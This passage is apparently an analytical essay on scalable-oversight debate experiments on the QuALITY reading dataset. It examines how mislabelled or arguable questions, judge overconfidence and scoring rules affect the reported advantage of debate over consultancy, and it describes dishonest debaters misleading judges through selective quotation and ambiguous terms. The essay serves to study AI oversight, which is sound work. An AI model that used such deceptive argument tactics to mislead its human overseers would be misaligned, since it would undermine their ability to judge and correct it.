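The loss in "The Avenger" can be explained without a theory about the question writer. The narrator, Robert, is a superhuman created to be logical. In the opening scene, he has killed Peter, the scientist behind his creation. The question was what readers can understand about that scene by the end. The marked answer was that Robert is conflicted, and the distractor was that he has completely embraced cold logic.

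The honest debater quoted the tear that runs down Robert's cheek in the opening. The dishonest debater quoted Robert saying that he doesn't comprehend hate, fear, joy and love, and explained that the story jumps back in time after the opening. The judge discounted the tear as "early information". But the question was about the opening scene, and by the dishonest debater's own account, the tear comes after the events in the rest of the story. The honest debater could have pointed this out in one more round, but the judge guessed that there would be no follow-up and stopped, with 70 per cent probability on the distractor.

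(The question does call for interpretation, and Robert also says in the opening that something inside him is dead. A longer debate might have shown that the distractor was a respectable answer. The judge ended the debate before anyone could find out.)

Judges sometimes decided just as hastily and still chose the marked answer. The study counts one such debate, about "The Five Hells of Orion", as a success. The judge in this randomly chosen debate read only the opening statements, decided that a man in a prison cell would not logically feel excitement, and put 99 per cent on the marked answer, "Alarm".

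The debate on "Jupiter's Joke", the only loss among the five randomly chosen human debates, involved both a doubtful question and mistakes by the honest debater. The question asked what the title meant. In the answer marked correct, the joke is that a convict must face supposedly deadly creatures on Jupiter who turn out to be less dangerous than he thought. In the distractor, the creatures are tricking him and plan to hold him for ransom. The dishonest debater admitted there was no direct evidence of such a plan, which he or she blamed on the story being cut off. The honest debater admitted that the story doesn't really discuss a joke.

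The honest debater also said that some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter when they were on Mars, and admitted the mistake when the opponent corrected it. The judge called this the second "flat-out lie" and put 90 per cent on the distractor, saying that the lies alone were enough reason to do so. Michael and colleagues treat the error as an honest misreading. The emeralds' location has little to do with the title's meaning, and the judge had been at 50 per cent one round earlier, which is about right for a question like this.

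In "Stalemate in Space", the marked answer was that Perat, a telepathic official, trusted a woman called Evelyn because she had fooled him. The honest debater supported this with a good quotation, that Perat "had accepted her at her own face value", but also lied by saying that another woman was responsible for a shooting that Evelyn carried out. The opponent exposed this lie and won with 99 per cent. The judge missed the opponent's own false claim that Evelyn could not fool Perat, even though it was central to the question and the shooting was a side issue.

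This debate is therefore a poor example of either an undeserved loss or a clear deception. The judge had the right quotation from the first round onward but ended up almost certain of the wrong answer because the debater defending it seemed more trustworthy.

### Why the score rewards predicting the mark

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because their debaters were fallible and judges could not always tell whether a debater had lied. They instead asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Judges still usually voted against obvious liars, as in the last two debates.

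The scoring rule fits this instruction exactly. Suppose that a judge believes there is a probability *q* that the writer marked option A, and reports a probability *p* for A. After *t* decisions to continue, the judge's expected score is

$$E(p) = q\log_2 p + (1-q)\log_2(1-p) - 0.05\,t$$

The penalty for length does not depend on *p*. Setting the slope of the rest to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = q$$

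The curve bends downwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the maximum. The judge does best by reporting the probability that A is the marked answer, and the probability that A is true matters only as evidence about which answer is marked.

To see how the two can differ, take a question with exactly one true option. Let *r* be the judge's probability that A is true and *e* the chance that the writer marked the wrong option. Then

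$$q = r(1-e) + (1-r)\,e$$

If the writer never errs, *q* equals *r* and the judge can report the truth. But suppose the judge is certain that Captain Voss shut down her engine to avoid the customs inspector, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the writer missed the log entry and marked "overheating". The judge's best report then gives the true answer 20 per cent, for an expected score of −0.72. Giving it 99 per cent would lower the expected score to −5.32.

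Asking judges to predict which answer is marked correct gives them something definite to estimate when the question is flawed, though it may seem perverse to reward them for backing an answer they know to be false. In "Rx", neither option was true, but the two probabilities had to add up to one. A judge considering only whether each option was true would have wanted to enter zero for both, but could still estimate how likely each was to be marked correct.

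It also allows a debater to defend a false answer without lying. The debater assigned "Blood, Brain" did this by conceding the facts and arguing about the writer. A debater assigned "overheating" in the Voss story could likewise stay honest by showing the judge the log entry and arguing that a hurried writer would have missed it. If the judge agreed, the study would record an honest win.

The drawback is that accuracy now partly measures how well judges can guess what a question writer was thinking. This hardly matters on sound questions, but on mislabelled ones, two judges who understand the story equally well can get opposite results because one is more willing to assume the writer made a mistake.

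### Real users have no answer key

In their discussion of ground truth, Michael and colleagues accept that some of their questions are arguable or contain mistakes, and that some answers marked correct are wrong. They say debates on these questions become arguments about what the question writer had in mind and what mistakes the writer might have made.

Someone who asks a deployed AI system a question has not marked an answer in advance. If the question is ambiguous, the right reading depends on that person's situation, values and reasons for asking. The debaters would have to get this information from a user profile, infer it from the conversation, or ask. Michael and colleagues suggest that the rules might need to change so that debaters can question the judge before committing to an answer. Someone who asks about the primary benefit of becoming a changeling may want to know why the hero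 agreed to it or why the law allowed it, and a debater could find out which in one exchange.

"Rx" would be even easier to fix. Michael and colleagues propose that in future AI debates, each debater should produce its own answer, so a debater could answer "medicine and surgery".

Judges' skill at guessing which answer a question writer marked as correct is therefore of little use outside the experiment, and their failures at it are not very worrying. A deployed system would face a harder version of the same task. A question writer chooses the answer before the debate begins, but a user may not have decided what the question means, and debaters who help the user decide can also steer that decision.

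### What the stated probabilities add

A judge who is 60 per cent sure of the marked answer gets the same credit for accuracy as one who is 99 per cent sure, but the score distinguishes between them. The scores for the following sessions come from applying the study's formula to each judge's final probabilities and the number of times the judge continued.

| Session | Final probability on marked answer | Counted as | Judge's score | Answer the story supports |
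|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| "The Cool War", debate | 99% | Correct | −0.11 | Marked answer |
| "Muck Man", consultancy | 90% | Correct | −0.55 | Marked answer, on the natural reading |
| "Rx", debate | 60% | Correct | −0.79 | Neither |
| "The Avenger", debate | 30% | Wrong | −1.74 | Probably the marked answer |
| "The Cool War", consultancy | 40% | Wrong | −1.82 | Marked answer |
| "Jupiter's Joke", debate | 10% | Wrong | −3.42 | Unclear |
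| "Stalemate in Space", debate | 1% | Wrong | −6.79 | Marked answer |

The last four cases have the same accuracy, but the judges' confidence differed. The first two of those judges reported that they were unsure. The "Cool War" consultancy scores slightly worse than "The Avenger" only because the judge was penalized for ten extra speeches. The last two judges were confident in the distractor, though neither distractor justified that confidence.

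A judge should end up near 50 per cent on an arguable question, so a narrow loss on one is weak evidence of anything. Michael and colleagues hope that debate can "fail gracefully" in this way when the arguments don't settle the question. The judge in "Rx" came close to that result. So did the judge of a debate between AI systems about the humility of Si, the space pilot whose story had already been used in the 2022 experiments. That judge asked for an unbiased summary and stopped at 68 per cent for the marked answer.

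There are fewer innocent explanations when a judge is confident in an answer that the key marks wrong. One is that the key is mistaken and the judge's answer fits the story. Otherwise, somebody has misled the judge or the judge has made a mistake. Michael and colleagues report that when judges of human debates were at least 95 per cent confident, they chose the marked answer only 88 per cent of the time.

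Flawed questions should have made judges more cautious. An ideal judge who understood every story perfectly but couldn't tell which questions were flawed could be right at most 92.5 per cent of the time. This judge should report about 92.5 per cent confidence on every question, for an average score of −0.38 before the penalty for length. Reporting 99 per cent would lower the average to −0.51, a difference equal to the penalty for two and a half extra rounds of debate. Real judges also misread arguments, so they had even less reason to report 99 per cent.

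Judges still often reported near-certainty. In four of the five randomly chosen human debates, the judge finished at 99 per cent for the marked answer. One of these, about "The Princess and the Physicist", ended when the judge complained that the debate had taken too long and voted against a debater for using annoying emojis, "even if" that debater was the honest one. In a consultancy about "The Desert and the Stars", the consultant called the question "really weird" because it asked about women's authority, which the story does not explicitly discuss. The judge put 98 per cent on the marked answer while remarking that key evidence could be missing. Both verdicts were correct, but neither judge can have meant the probability literally.

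Judges of human debates scored −0.89 on average. If they had favoured the same answers but always stated 84 per cent confidence, matching their actual accuracy, they would have averaged about −0.72 with debates of the same length. They could not have known their accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows roughly how much overconfidence lowered their scores.

It also means that a few bad labels can do more damage to the average score than to accuracy. If a question is mislabelled and the judge ends up 99 per cent sure of the true answer, the average over 154 debates falls by 0.04. Four such questions would lower it by as much as the gap between −0.89 and −0.72.

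However, wrong labels can't explain the whole pattern of judges' confidence. Below 90 per cent confidence, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, choosing the marked answer more often than their stated probabilities implied. Wrong labels would normally make judges look less accurate than they claim at every confidence level above 50 per cent, so something other than the answer key must have made these judges too cautious when they had good evidence and too confident once they had made up their minds.

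## What label errors do to the comparison of debate with consultancy

Michael and colleagues scored debates and consultancies against the same answer key, so errors in the key distort both debate's 84 per cent accuracy and consultancy's 74 per cent. The claim that debate works better depends on the gap between these figures, which wrong labels usually change much less than they change the error rates.

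### How wrong labels shrink the gap

Suppose judges reach the true answer with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the marked answers is wrong. Suppose also that wrong labels are equally common in both conditions and that judges are as good at finding the truth on mislabelled questions as on others. A judge then matches the marked answer either by being right about a correctly labelled question or by being wrong about a mislabelled one:

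$$\text{observed accuracy} = (1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a) = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Subtracting the figure for consultancy from the figure for debate removes the lone *e*:

$$\text{observed gap} = (1-2e)\,(a_{\text{debate}} - a_{\text{consultancy}})$$

As in the 2022 experiments, any benefit from debate is scored as a harm on mislabelled questions, so these questions cancel part of debate's lead over consultancy. They can't create a lead where there is none, or reverse one unless more than half of the labels are wrong. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same effect in medical trials, where misclassifying patients' responses at random makes a treatment look less effective than it is.

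Solving for *a* gives the corrected accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - e}{1-2e}$$

Epidemiologists use a more general version, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works even if the test misses sick people and falsely flags healthy ones at different rates.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
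|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 84.0% | 74.0% | 10.0 points |
| 5% | 87.8% | 76.7% | 11.1 points |
| 10% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 12.5 points |
| 16% | 100.0% | 85.3% | 14.7 points |

(The 92.5 per cent in the third row has nothing to do with the accuracy ceiling, which happens to have the same value.)

If 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, the true error rate in debate would be 7.5 per cent instead of the published 16, but the gap between debate and consultancy would grow by only 2.5 percentage points. The last row shows the largest possible share of wrong labels, because any larger share would require debate judges to be right more than 100 per cent of the time.

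Arguable questions have a similar effect. If judges split evenly on a share *c* of the questions, the observed accuracy is (1 − *c*)*a* + *c*/2. This equals the earlier expression when *c* is twice *e*, so if 10 per cent of the questions are arguable in this way, the corrected figures are the same as with 5 per cent wrong labels, 87.8 and 76.7 per cent. The only difference is that *a* now means accuracy on the sound questions, because the arguable ones have no true answer.

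Debaters rated about 10 per cent of the answers marked correct as evenly balanced with the alternative, and 3 per cent as weaker than it. If the labels in the first group are right half the time and those in the second are always wrong, judges' estimated accuracy is 90.5 per cent with debate and 78.6 per cent with consultancy, a gap of 11.9 points.

### A larger gap is not stronger evidence

The correction increases both the gap and its standard error, dividing each by 1 − 2*e*. The result for the standard error follows from the variance formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026). Because both increase by the same factor, the evidence that the gap differs from zero is exactly as strong as before.

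Not knowing *e* adds uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3 per cent of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error arose because the study used to check the test had included only 32 people without HIV. The debated questions have no such check apart from the debaters' ratings. Although this makes the true accuracy of debate much less certain, it hardly affects whether debate beats consultancy, because the gap has the same sign for every plausible *e*.

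The published result was only just significant. Judges were correct in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, which gives a p-value of 0.043. If the judge had chosen the distractor in one more debate, the p-value would have been 0.059. That could easily have happened in the debate about "Rx", where the judge chose the marked answer more or less by default. Debate's advantage would barely have changed, but a result that one confused judge can push across the usual significance threshold needs repeating, however good the labels are.

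### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that flawed questions are equally common in debates and consultancies. But Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and introduced consultancy only in June, and they didn't use the same set of questions for both. The debates covered about 107 questions and the consultancies about 61, so at least 46 of the debated questions had no consultancy.

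*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* includes simulations of a test that detected 97.5 per cent of infections among vaccinated people and 92.5 per cent among the unvaccinated. These unequal rates made the vaccine look less effective than it was, and swapping them made it look more effective. If the consultancies had happened to get more of the bad questions, debate would likewise look better than it is.

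Label errors would have to be much more common in consultancy than in debate to produce the whole gap. If judges found the truth 84 per cent of the time with either method and no debate had a wrong label, about 15 per cent of the consultancy labels, or 14 of the 96, would have to be wrong to bring consultancy down to 74 per cent. Judges would have found the true answer in about 12 of those sessions and been marked wrong. Yet the coders tagged only one of the 25 lost consultancies as having a bad question, against three of the 24 lost debates, so the limited evidence suggests an imbalance in the other direction.

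An imbalance in arguable questions is harder to rule out, because the coders had no tag for them. To explain the whole ten-point gap, questions that judges get right only half the time would have to make up 29 per cent of the consultancies and none of the debates. A difference that large is unlikely, since Michael and colleagues used the same rule to select questions for both. A smaller difference could still account for a few of the ten points.

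Even with identical questions, judges may answer the arguable ones differently under the two methods. In a consultancy about whether Captain Voss felt relieved or ashamed, the judge hears a case for only one answer and may well accept it. Because the consultant is assigned each answer half the time, the judge will still match the answer key about half the time. In a debate, the judge hears both cases and may notice clues to which answer the question writer had in mind. If 10 per cent of questions were arguable and these clues let debate judges pick the marked answer on three out of four of them, debate would gain 2.5 points over consultancy, even though its judges had learned nothing more about the stories. Consultancy could also gain the advantage, since a judge in a long consultancy has plenty of time to think about the question writer, as the judge in "Muck Man" did.

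*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks (2021)* describes a precedent in image classification. Researchers gradually removed correctly labelled images from a test set, so that wrongly labelled ones made up a growing share, and at certain points the ranking of two models changed. Under the simple formula, wrong labels can reverse a ranking only when they are in the majority. If a ranking reverses before then, the models differ in how they handle the mislabelled images in particular, even though both faced the same test.

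Debate has also beaten consultancy on questions from outside QuALITY. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)*, people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading arguments from AI systems. Among those with mainstream beliefs about the disease, debate raised accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4 to 55.9. Errors by QuALITY's question writers can't have caused that difference.

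### Why deleting the bad losses makes things worse

Removing the three debate losses that the coders blamed on bad questions would leave 130 correct verdicts out of 151, or 86.1 per cent. Removing the one such consultancy loss would leave 71 out of 95, or 74.7 per cent. The gap would grow to 11.4 percentage points and the p-value would fall from 0.043 to 0.025, so the evidence for debate would look stronger.

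But the equally bad question in "Rx" would stay in the data, because the coders examined only the losses. Removing losses on bad questions while keeping wins on equally bad ones can only raise accuracy.

Deleting only losses raises accuracy even if the reason for deleting them has no effect on the judges. Suppose a quarter of the debates were about stories with robots in them, and judges did exactly as well on these as on the rest. About six of the 24 losses would involve robots, and deleting those six would raise accuracy from 84 to 88 per cent. A looser definition of a bad question allows more losses to be deleted, which raises accuracy further. On the most generous reading of the coders' tags, ten losses might be blamed on the question, and deleting them all would bring debate to 90 per cent.

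Medical researchers call this mistake discrepant resolution, or discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference test, then run a third test only on the patients for whom the two disagree. If both original tests were wrong about a patient, the error goes undetected. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that researchers typically advise against the practice because it gives biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also singles it out as an inappropriate practice.

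Researchers can avoid this bias by coding both wins and losses without knowing the verdicts. They should drop ill-posed questions, but they can keep mislabelled ones if they correct the labels and rescore every session, which will turn some losses into wins and some wins into losses.

### Were 40 per cent of judges really deceived?

When human consultants argued for the distractor, judges chose it 40 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues describe these judges as deceived, but some of the consultants may have been defending a reasonable answer, or even the correct one.

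With the 96 consultancies split evenly, about 19 of the 48 consultants defending the distractor won, as did about 42 of the 48 defending the marked answer, or 88 per cent. Let *d* be the chance that a judge believes a consultant defending a false answer, and *h* the chance that a judge believes one defending a true answer. With a share *e* of wrong labels,

$$0.40 = (1-e)\,d + e\,h \qquad 0.88 = (1-e)\,h + e\,d$$

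Solving the two equations gives a deception rate of 37 per cent if 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, and 34 per cent if 10 per cent are.

Arguable questions could lower the rate by a similar amount. At worst, consultants would win every time on these questions, because the judge hears a respectable case and no reply. If 10 per cent of the questions were arguable, they would account for about five of the 19 wins. The remaining 14 wins, out of 43 consultancies on sound questions, would still give a deception rate of 33 per cent. Arguable questions could explain all 19 wins only if they made up 40 per cent of the total.

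Sampling error matters more than either correction. With only 48 sessions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 40 per cent figure runs from about 27 to 54 per cent. The figure also counts judges who only slightly favoured the distractor, like the one who ended the consultancy about "The Cool War" with 60 per cent confidence in it.

The split also shows that debate's whole advantage comes from the sessions with a dishonest consultant. Judges did about as well with an honest consultant (88 per cent) as with two debaters (84 per cent). Khan and colleagues found much the same with arguments written by AI systems. Their judges performed similarly in debates and in consultancies where the consultant defended the correct answer, but their performance varied widely when the consultant defended the wrong one.

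The size of the gap therefore depends on how often the consultant defends a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues set this at half the time and acknowledge that a model trained on human ratings may be right more often. On their figures, consultancy would match debate if the consultant defended the wrong answer about one time in eight. This estimate is very rough because it rests on about six losses with honest consultants. But changing the share of dishonest consultants would affect the comparison far more than any plausible number of wrong labels.

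### What the robustness checks can rule out

The p-value of 0.04 assumes that the sessions are independent, which Michael and colleagues say is not strictly true. They used several questions per story, repeated some questions, and had a changing group of participants. They ran two checks to see whether this affected the result.

For the changing group, they fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each condition while allowing some judges to be better than others:

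$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_s + u_j + u_{sj})$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. β₀ sets the baseline for human debate, β<sub>s</sub> is the effect of condition *s*, *u<sub>j</sub>* is the general skill of judge *j*, and *u<sub>sj</sub>* is that judge's particular skill in condition *s*. The estimated baseline was 1.8 and the estimated effect of human consultancy was −0.7, which gives an average judge 86 per cent accuracy in debate and 75 per cent in consultancy. The difference remains statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487).

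This makes it less likely that debate did better simply because it had better judges. But the model has no term for the question or the story, so it doesn't correct for label errors. If the consultancies had included more of the bad questions, the model would attribute the resulting drop in measured accuracy to consultancy. The model also doesn't adjust for practice, although judges had been judging debates for months before they saw a consultancy.

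The other check was the comparison of variances, which for debates gave no sign that the same questions kept losing. The results for consultancies are similar:

| | Overall variance | Within stories | Within questions | Sessions per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human debate | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| Human consultancy | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.57 |

The variance within questions is no lower than the overall variance in either condition, but with so few repeats the check could easily have missed a real effect.

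There are about 1.5 sessions per question, so most questions have only one, which gives no variance to measure, and most of the others have two. The sample variance of a pair of outcomes is zero if they agree and 0.5 if they differ, so an average variance of 0.15 means that about 30 per cent of pairs differed, or about 14 of at most 48 pairs of debates. We would expect about 13 differing pairs if the question had no effect on the outcome, and about 9 if the debaters' ratings are right. The result favours the idea that questions had little effect, but only by a few pairs.

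Two sessions are also too few to show that a particular question is bad. If judges get 16 per cent of debates wrong at random, they will get both debates in a pair wrong about one time in 40, so one such pair among 48 would be unsurprising. Consultancies are harder still to compare, because two consultants on the same question may have defended different answers, so their sessions can easily end differently even if the question is sound.

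### A design with enough repeats

A better experiment would use the same questions for debate and consultancy, and repeat each one many times. With eight debates per question, researchers could flag any question that the honest debater lost at least three times. This would flag 86 per cent of questions on which the honest debater has an even chance of losing, but only 4 per cent of those on which the honest debater normally loses one debate in ten. With two debates per question, flagging those lost twice would catch only a quarter of the even-chance questions.

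Each question would also need eight consultancies, four for each answer, making 16 sessions. Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, of whom two or three read each story, and nobody could judge the same story twice. That leaves 16 or 17 judges per story, just enough for one question. Their 250 human sessions would have covered about 15 questions, too few to estimate how common bad questions are. Forty questions would take 640 sessions. More people would also need to read each story, because otherwise the same two debaters would argue one question eight times and learn each other's best arguments.

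Khan and colleagues came closer to this, with about 20 human verdicts on each of 47 questions. Accuracy varied less from question to question in debate than in consultancy. But some of the variation in consultancy may have been due to chance, because some questions received more consultants defending the correct answer than others did. The researchers corrected for a similar imbalance between judges by giving equal weight to each judge's accuracy with correct consultants and with incorrect ones. Assigning equal numbers of correct and incorrect consultants to every question would prevent the problem.

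Using the same questions in both conditions would also ensure that neither condition got more bad labels than the other. A wrong label would still reverse the apparent gap on that question, but it could no longer lower the score of only one method.

Repeating the debates would not be enough to show that a label is wrong. If the honest debater loses all eight debates on a question, the label may be wrong, or the distractor may be supported by a lie that nobody knows how to refute. The verdicts would be the same in both cases, so only fresh readers of the whole story could tell which explanation was right.

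## Debates with AI debaters or independently checkable answers

An AI model can read a whole QuALITY story in seconds, so researchers who run debates between AI systems can also give a model the full text and measure how often it agrees with the answer key. Others have avoided the answer key by using questions that a proof or a computer program can settle.

### How the AI debates on QuALITY chose their questions

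Khan and colleagues had copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, argue for the two answer options while 21 people judged. They kept a question only if every untimed validator chose the marked answer and rated the question as clear. They also required that fewer than half of the hurried readers answer it correctly, that it need a minimum amount of context, and that the writer's own label match the final one. The conditions about clarity and the writer's label go beyond the rule that Michael and colleagues used. The label condition excludes questions whose writer had a different answer in mind.

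The researchers also read the questions for the human judges and removed any that made no sense with two options, such as those with "none of the above" as an answer. That check might well have caught "Rx", where the marked answer was "Unknown".

Judges reached the marked answer in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies. Michael and colleagues had found no such benefit with GPT-4 as the debater, at 78 per cent in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy. When GPT-4-Turbo judged with the full story, it chose the marked answer 92.5 per cent of the time, which happens to equal the ceiling that Michael and colleagues calculated from their debaters' ratings. Khan and colleagues did not test people with the full text, but they cite the 89 per cent accuracy that Pang and colleagues found on HARD questions and expect people to do better on the filtered ones.

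Two other studies used QuALITY with AI systems in every role, and they tell us less about the labels.

| | Questions | Reader with the full text | Check of lost QuALITY debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | HARD, unanimous, rated clear, writer agrees | GPT-4-Turbo, 92.5% | Yes, but with no tag for bad labels |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Drawn from 400 of the same filtered questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 88% over three reading tasks | No, only of debates on other tasks |
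| Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | 433 HARD questions | None in the main text | None in the main text |

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to win debates and found that this raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Averaged over all the model versions they tested, the judge's accuracy was 77 per cent in debate and 68 per cent in consultancy. They took their questions from the HARD subset and mention no requirement that validators agree, so their test set probably contains more arguable questions than the others. One extract they print is about why a family is travelling together. The options are that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, or that they hope to make money. One debater quotes a woman who looks forward to a growing community with plenty of babies, and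 the other quotes a grandfather complaining that his relatives are waiting to inherit his fortune. Neither quotation gives a reason for the trip, so a judge who saw only these two could reasonably doubt the question.

Doubtful labels are unlikely to have produced the gain from training, though. The researchers rewarded the debaters for the judge's confidence, not for matching the answer key, and tested each version of the model on the same questions. If 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, then under the formula for the gap between two conditions, the measured gain of 4 points would correspond to a true gain of about 4.4.

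### What a full-text score measures

It is tempting to treat the 92.5 per cent from GPT-4-Turbo as the accuracy ceiling. Suppose that a share *e* of the marked answers is wrong. The reader chooses the marked answer on a share *r* of the correctly labelled questions and a share *s* of the mislabelled ones. The full-text score is then

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)\,r + e\,s$$

A perfect reader answers every sound question correctly (*r* = 1) and never agrees with a wrong label (*s* = 0), and so scores 1 − *e*, which is the ceiling. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, the ceiling is 95 per cent. A reader who answers 97 per cent of the sound questions correctly would score about 92 per cent if they never agreed with a wrong label, but about 97 per cent if they repeated every mistake the annotators made. A score can therefore fall above or below the ceiling, and 92.5 per cent is compatible with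 many wrong labels or with none.

A model could repeat the annotators' mistakes simply because it reads as they did. If Captain Voss's remark about an overheating engine stands out and her log entry does not, a model may well miss the log entry too. It could also have met the dataset in training, since QuALITY has been public since 2021. Khan and colleagues tested for this by giving AI judges the question and the two options without a story or a debate. The judges scored 48 per cent, about what guessing would give, so there is little sign that they had memorised the answers. (A model might still recall an answer once it sees the story, which this test would not detect.)

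People in the same position did better, at 60 per cent. That figure comes from 480 judgements on only 24 questions, so the choice of questions may have raised it. It still fits the suggestion that judges can sometimes work out from the wording which answer the question writer had in mind.

These full-text scores also predate the much newer models used in 2026 studies, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A stronger model should misread fewer stories, so a larger share of its disagreements with the answer key would come from faults in the key. But a person would still have to check each disagreement against the story.

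Disputed labels could also affect a result in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The paper includes a version of consultancy in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it would have chosen itself. With the full text, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the answer labelled correct on 88 per cent of the reading questions. The researchers counted the other 12 per cent as cases of a mistaken consultant. Judges did badly on these, and worse than when an ordinary consultant was assigned a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that these questions were harder than average, but wrong labels would also lower the judges' measured accuracy. If 3 per cent of the labels were wrong and Gemini found the true answer to each of those questions, a quarter of its supposed mistakes would be correct answers, and a judge who accepted them would be marked wrong despite being right.

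### What pooled verdicts can tell us

The human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues give better evidence about the labels. Each question received four to eight verdicts under each set of rules, so the researchers could combine them. When they added up the judges' stated confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy in debate rose from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent.

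Combining verdicts removes errors that differ from judge to judge. It can't help on questions where each judge is at least as likely to choose the distractor as the correct answer, because a majority is then wrong at least as often as a single judge. Errors on these questions should therefore remain in the pooled result. Only 2 to 5 of the original 12 percentage points of error remained, equivalent to one or two questions out of 47. This suggests that such questions caused at most about two fifths of the errors, and perhaps only a sixth.

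This limit does not cover some faulty questions. If judges choose the marked answer to an arguable question 70 per cent of the time, a simple majority of six will choose it about 84 per cent of the time, so pooling their votes hides nearly half of the errors. Pooling also hides a wrong label if the honest debater persuades most judges to accept it. The sample of 47 questions is also small.

The combined verdicts of people who had never seen the stories matched the answer key more often than the answers GPT-4-Turbo gave after reading them. Unless the two sets of questions differed a lot in quality, some of the model's disagreements with the key must have been mistakes.

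The coding of lost debates supports the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues tagged 67 per cent of them with poor use of evidence by the honest debater. Often the honest debater had not quoted a passage in the story that clearly proved the marked answer or disproved a claim by the opponent. When a passage proves the marked answer, the label is right. The honest debater also tended to repeat quotations from earlier rounds instead of looking for new ones.

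### Why AI debaters need a question they can argue about

Using questions with clear answers would avoid disputes over QuALITY's labels. Khan and colleagues tried this with other datasets, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. They found that AI debaters assigned a wrong answer would often concede or admit the flaw in their own argument. Judges can easily decide such debates, so their high accuracy doesn't measure how well they detect lies.

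QuALITY suffers less from this problem. Khan and colleagues explain that a story can be ambiguous enough for a model to argue for the wrong answer, especially when that answer is the best distractor. This ambiguity was part of their reason for choosing the dataset, but it also makes some of the labels doubtful. An ambiguous story can still have one best answer, and the fact that a model defends the distractor does not show whether it has found misleading quotations or a fair reading that the question writer overlooked.

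### Losses on questions with a settled answer

Wrong answers also win debates when nobody could dispute the label. In PrOntoQA, a program generates logic puzzles from simple statements, such as "Fae is a cat", along with the reasoning that leads to each answer. Changing "is" to "is not", or the reverse, in that reasoning produces the wrong option. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 12 debates on these puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the judge, chose the wrong option. The judge's own errors in logic caused eleven of the losses, and poor play by the honest debater caused one. The honest debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

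Losses like these worry people who work on oversight because the debater gave a good reply and still lost. But the judge in these debates was an AI. The researchers also looked only at losses, so we don't know how often the same reply succeeded.

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI held debates between human players on physics puzzles. In one, they debated what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Physics determines the answer, and the debaters understood it well, but most judges found the puzzles confusing. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates in free text did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Arnesen and colleagues list this work among the negative results with human debaters.

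The dishonest players used ambiguity effectively. In an argument about an iceberg with air trapped inside, a dishonest player could use "the iceberg's displacement" to mean the ice alone when defending one step, and the ice with its air when defending another. Each step was true under one of the two meanings, but neither meaning made the whole argument work. The honest player could see the trick and still struggle to explain it in a few hundred characters.

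The question here was sound, and the dishonest debater had introduced the ambiguity. The researchers countered this tactic with a form of cross-examination, which forces a debater to commit to one meaning before knowing which would be more useful. In a QuALITY debate, a coder might blame a loss like this on a badly worded question.

Even physics puzzles could be faulty. Preparing dishonest arguments led the researchers to notice that several promising questions were incomplete and that a different answer could reasonably be defended. A QuALITY debater may similarly notice an ambiguity that the validators missed.

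### Code and logic problems

Automated tests can mislabel computer programs, although they should give more reliable labels than a vote among readers. Elasky and Nakasako began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found that 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications. Debates helped them notice these problems because when two models disagreed about whether a program was correct, the cause was often an ambiguity in the task. Consultancies exposed fewer of these problems.

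Repairing the dataset raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Broken tests on 15 per cent of the tasks could explain at most 15 points of that gain, so the ambiguous tasks probably explain much of the rest. Repairing QuALITY could not raise accuracy this much in the human debates, because judges there already matched the marked answer 84 per cent of the time.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems with improved tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A puzzle answer counted as correct only if it matched a hidden grid exactly. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, produced a solution and defended it. Another copy, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

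The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For each class of answers, correct and incorrect, F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that were right with the share of that class the judge found:

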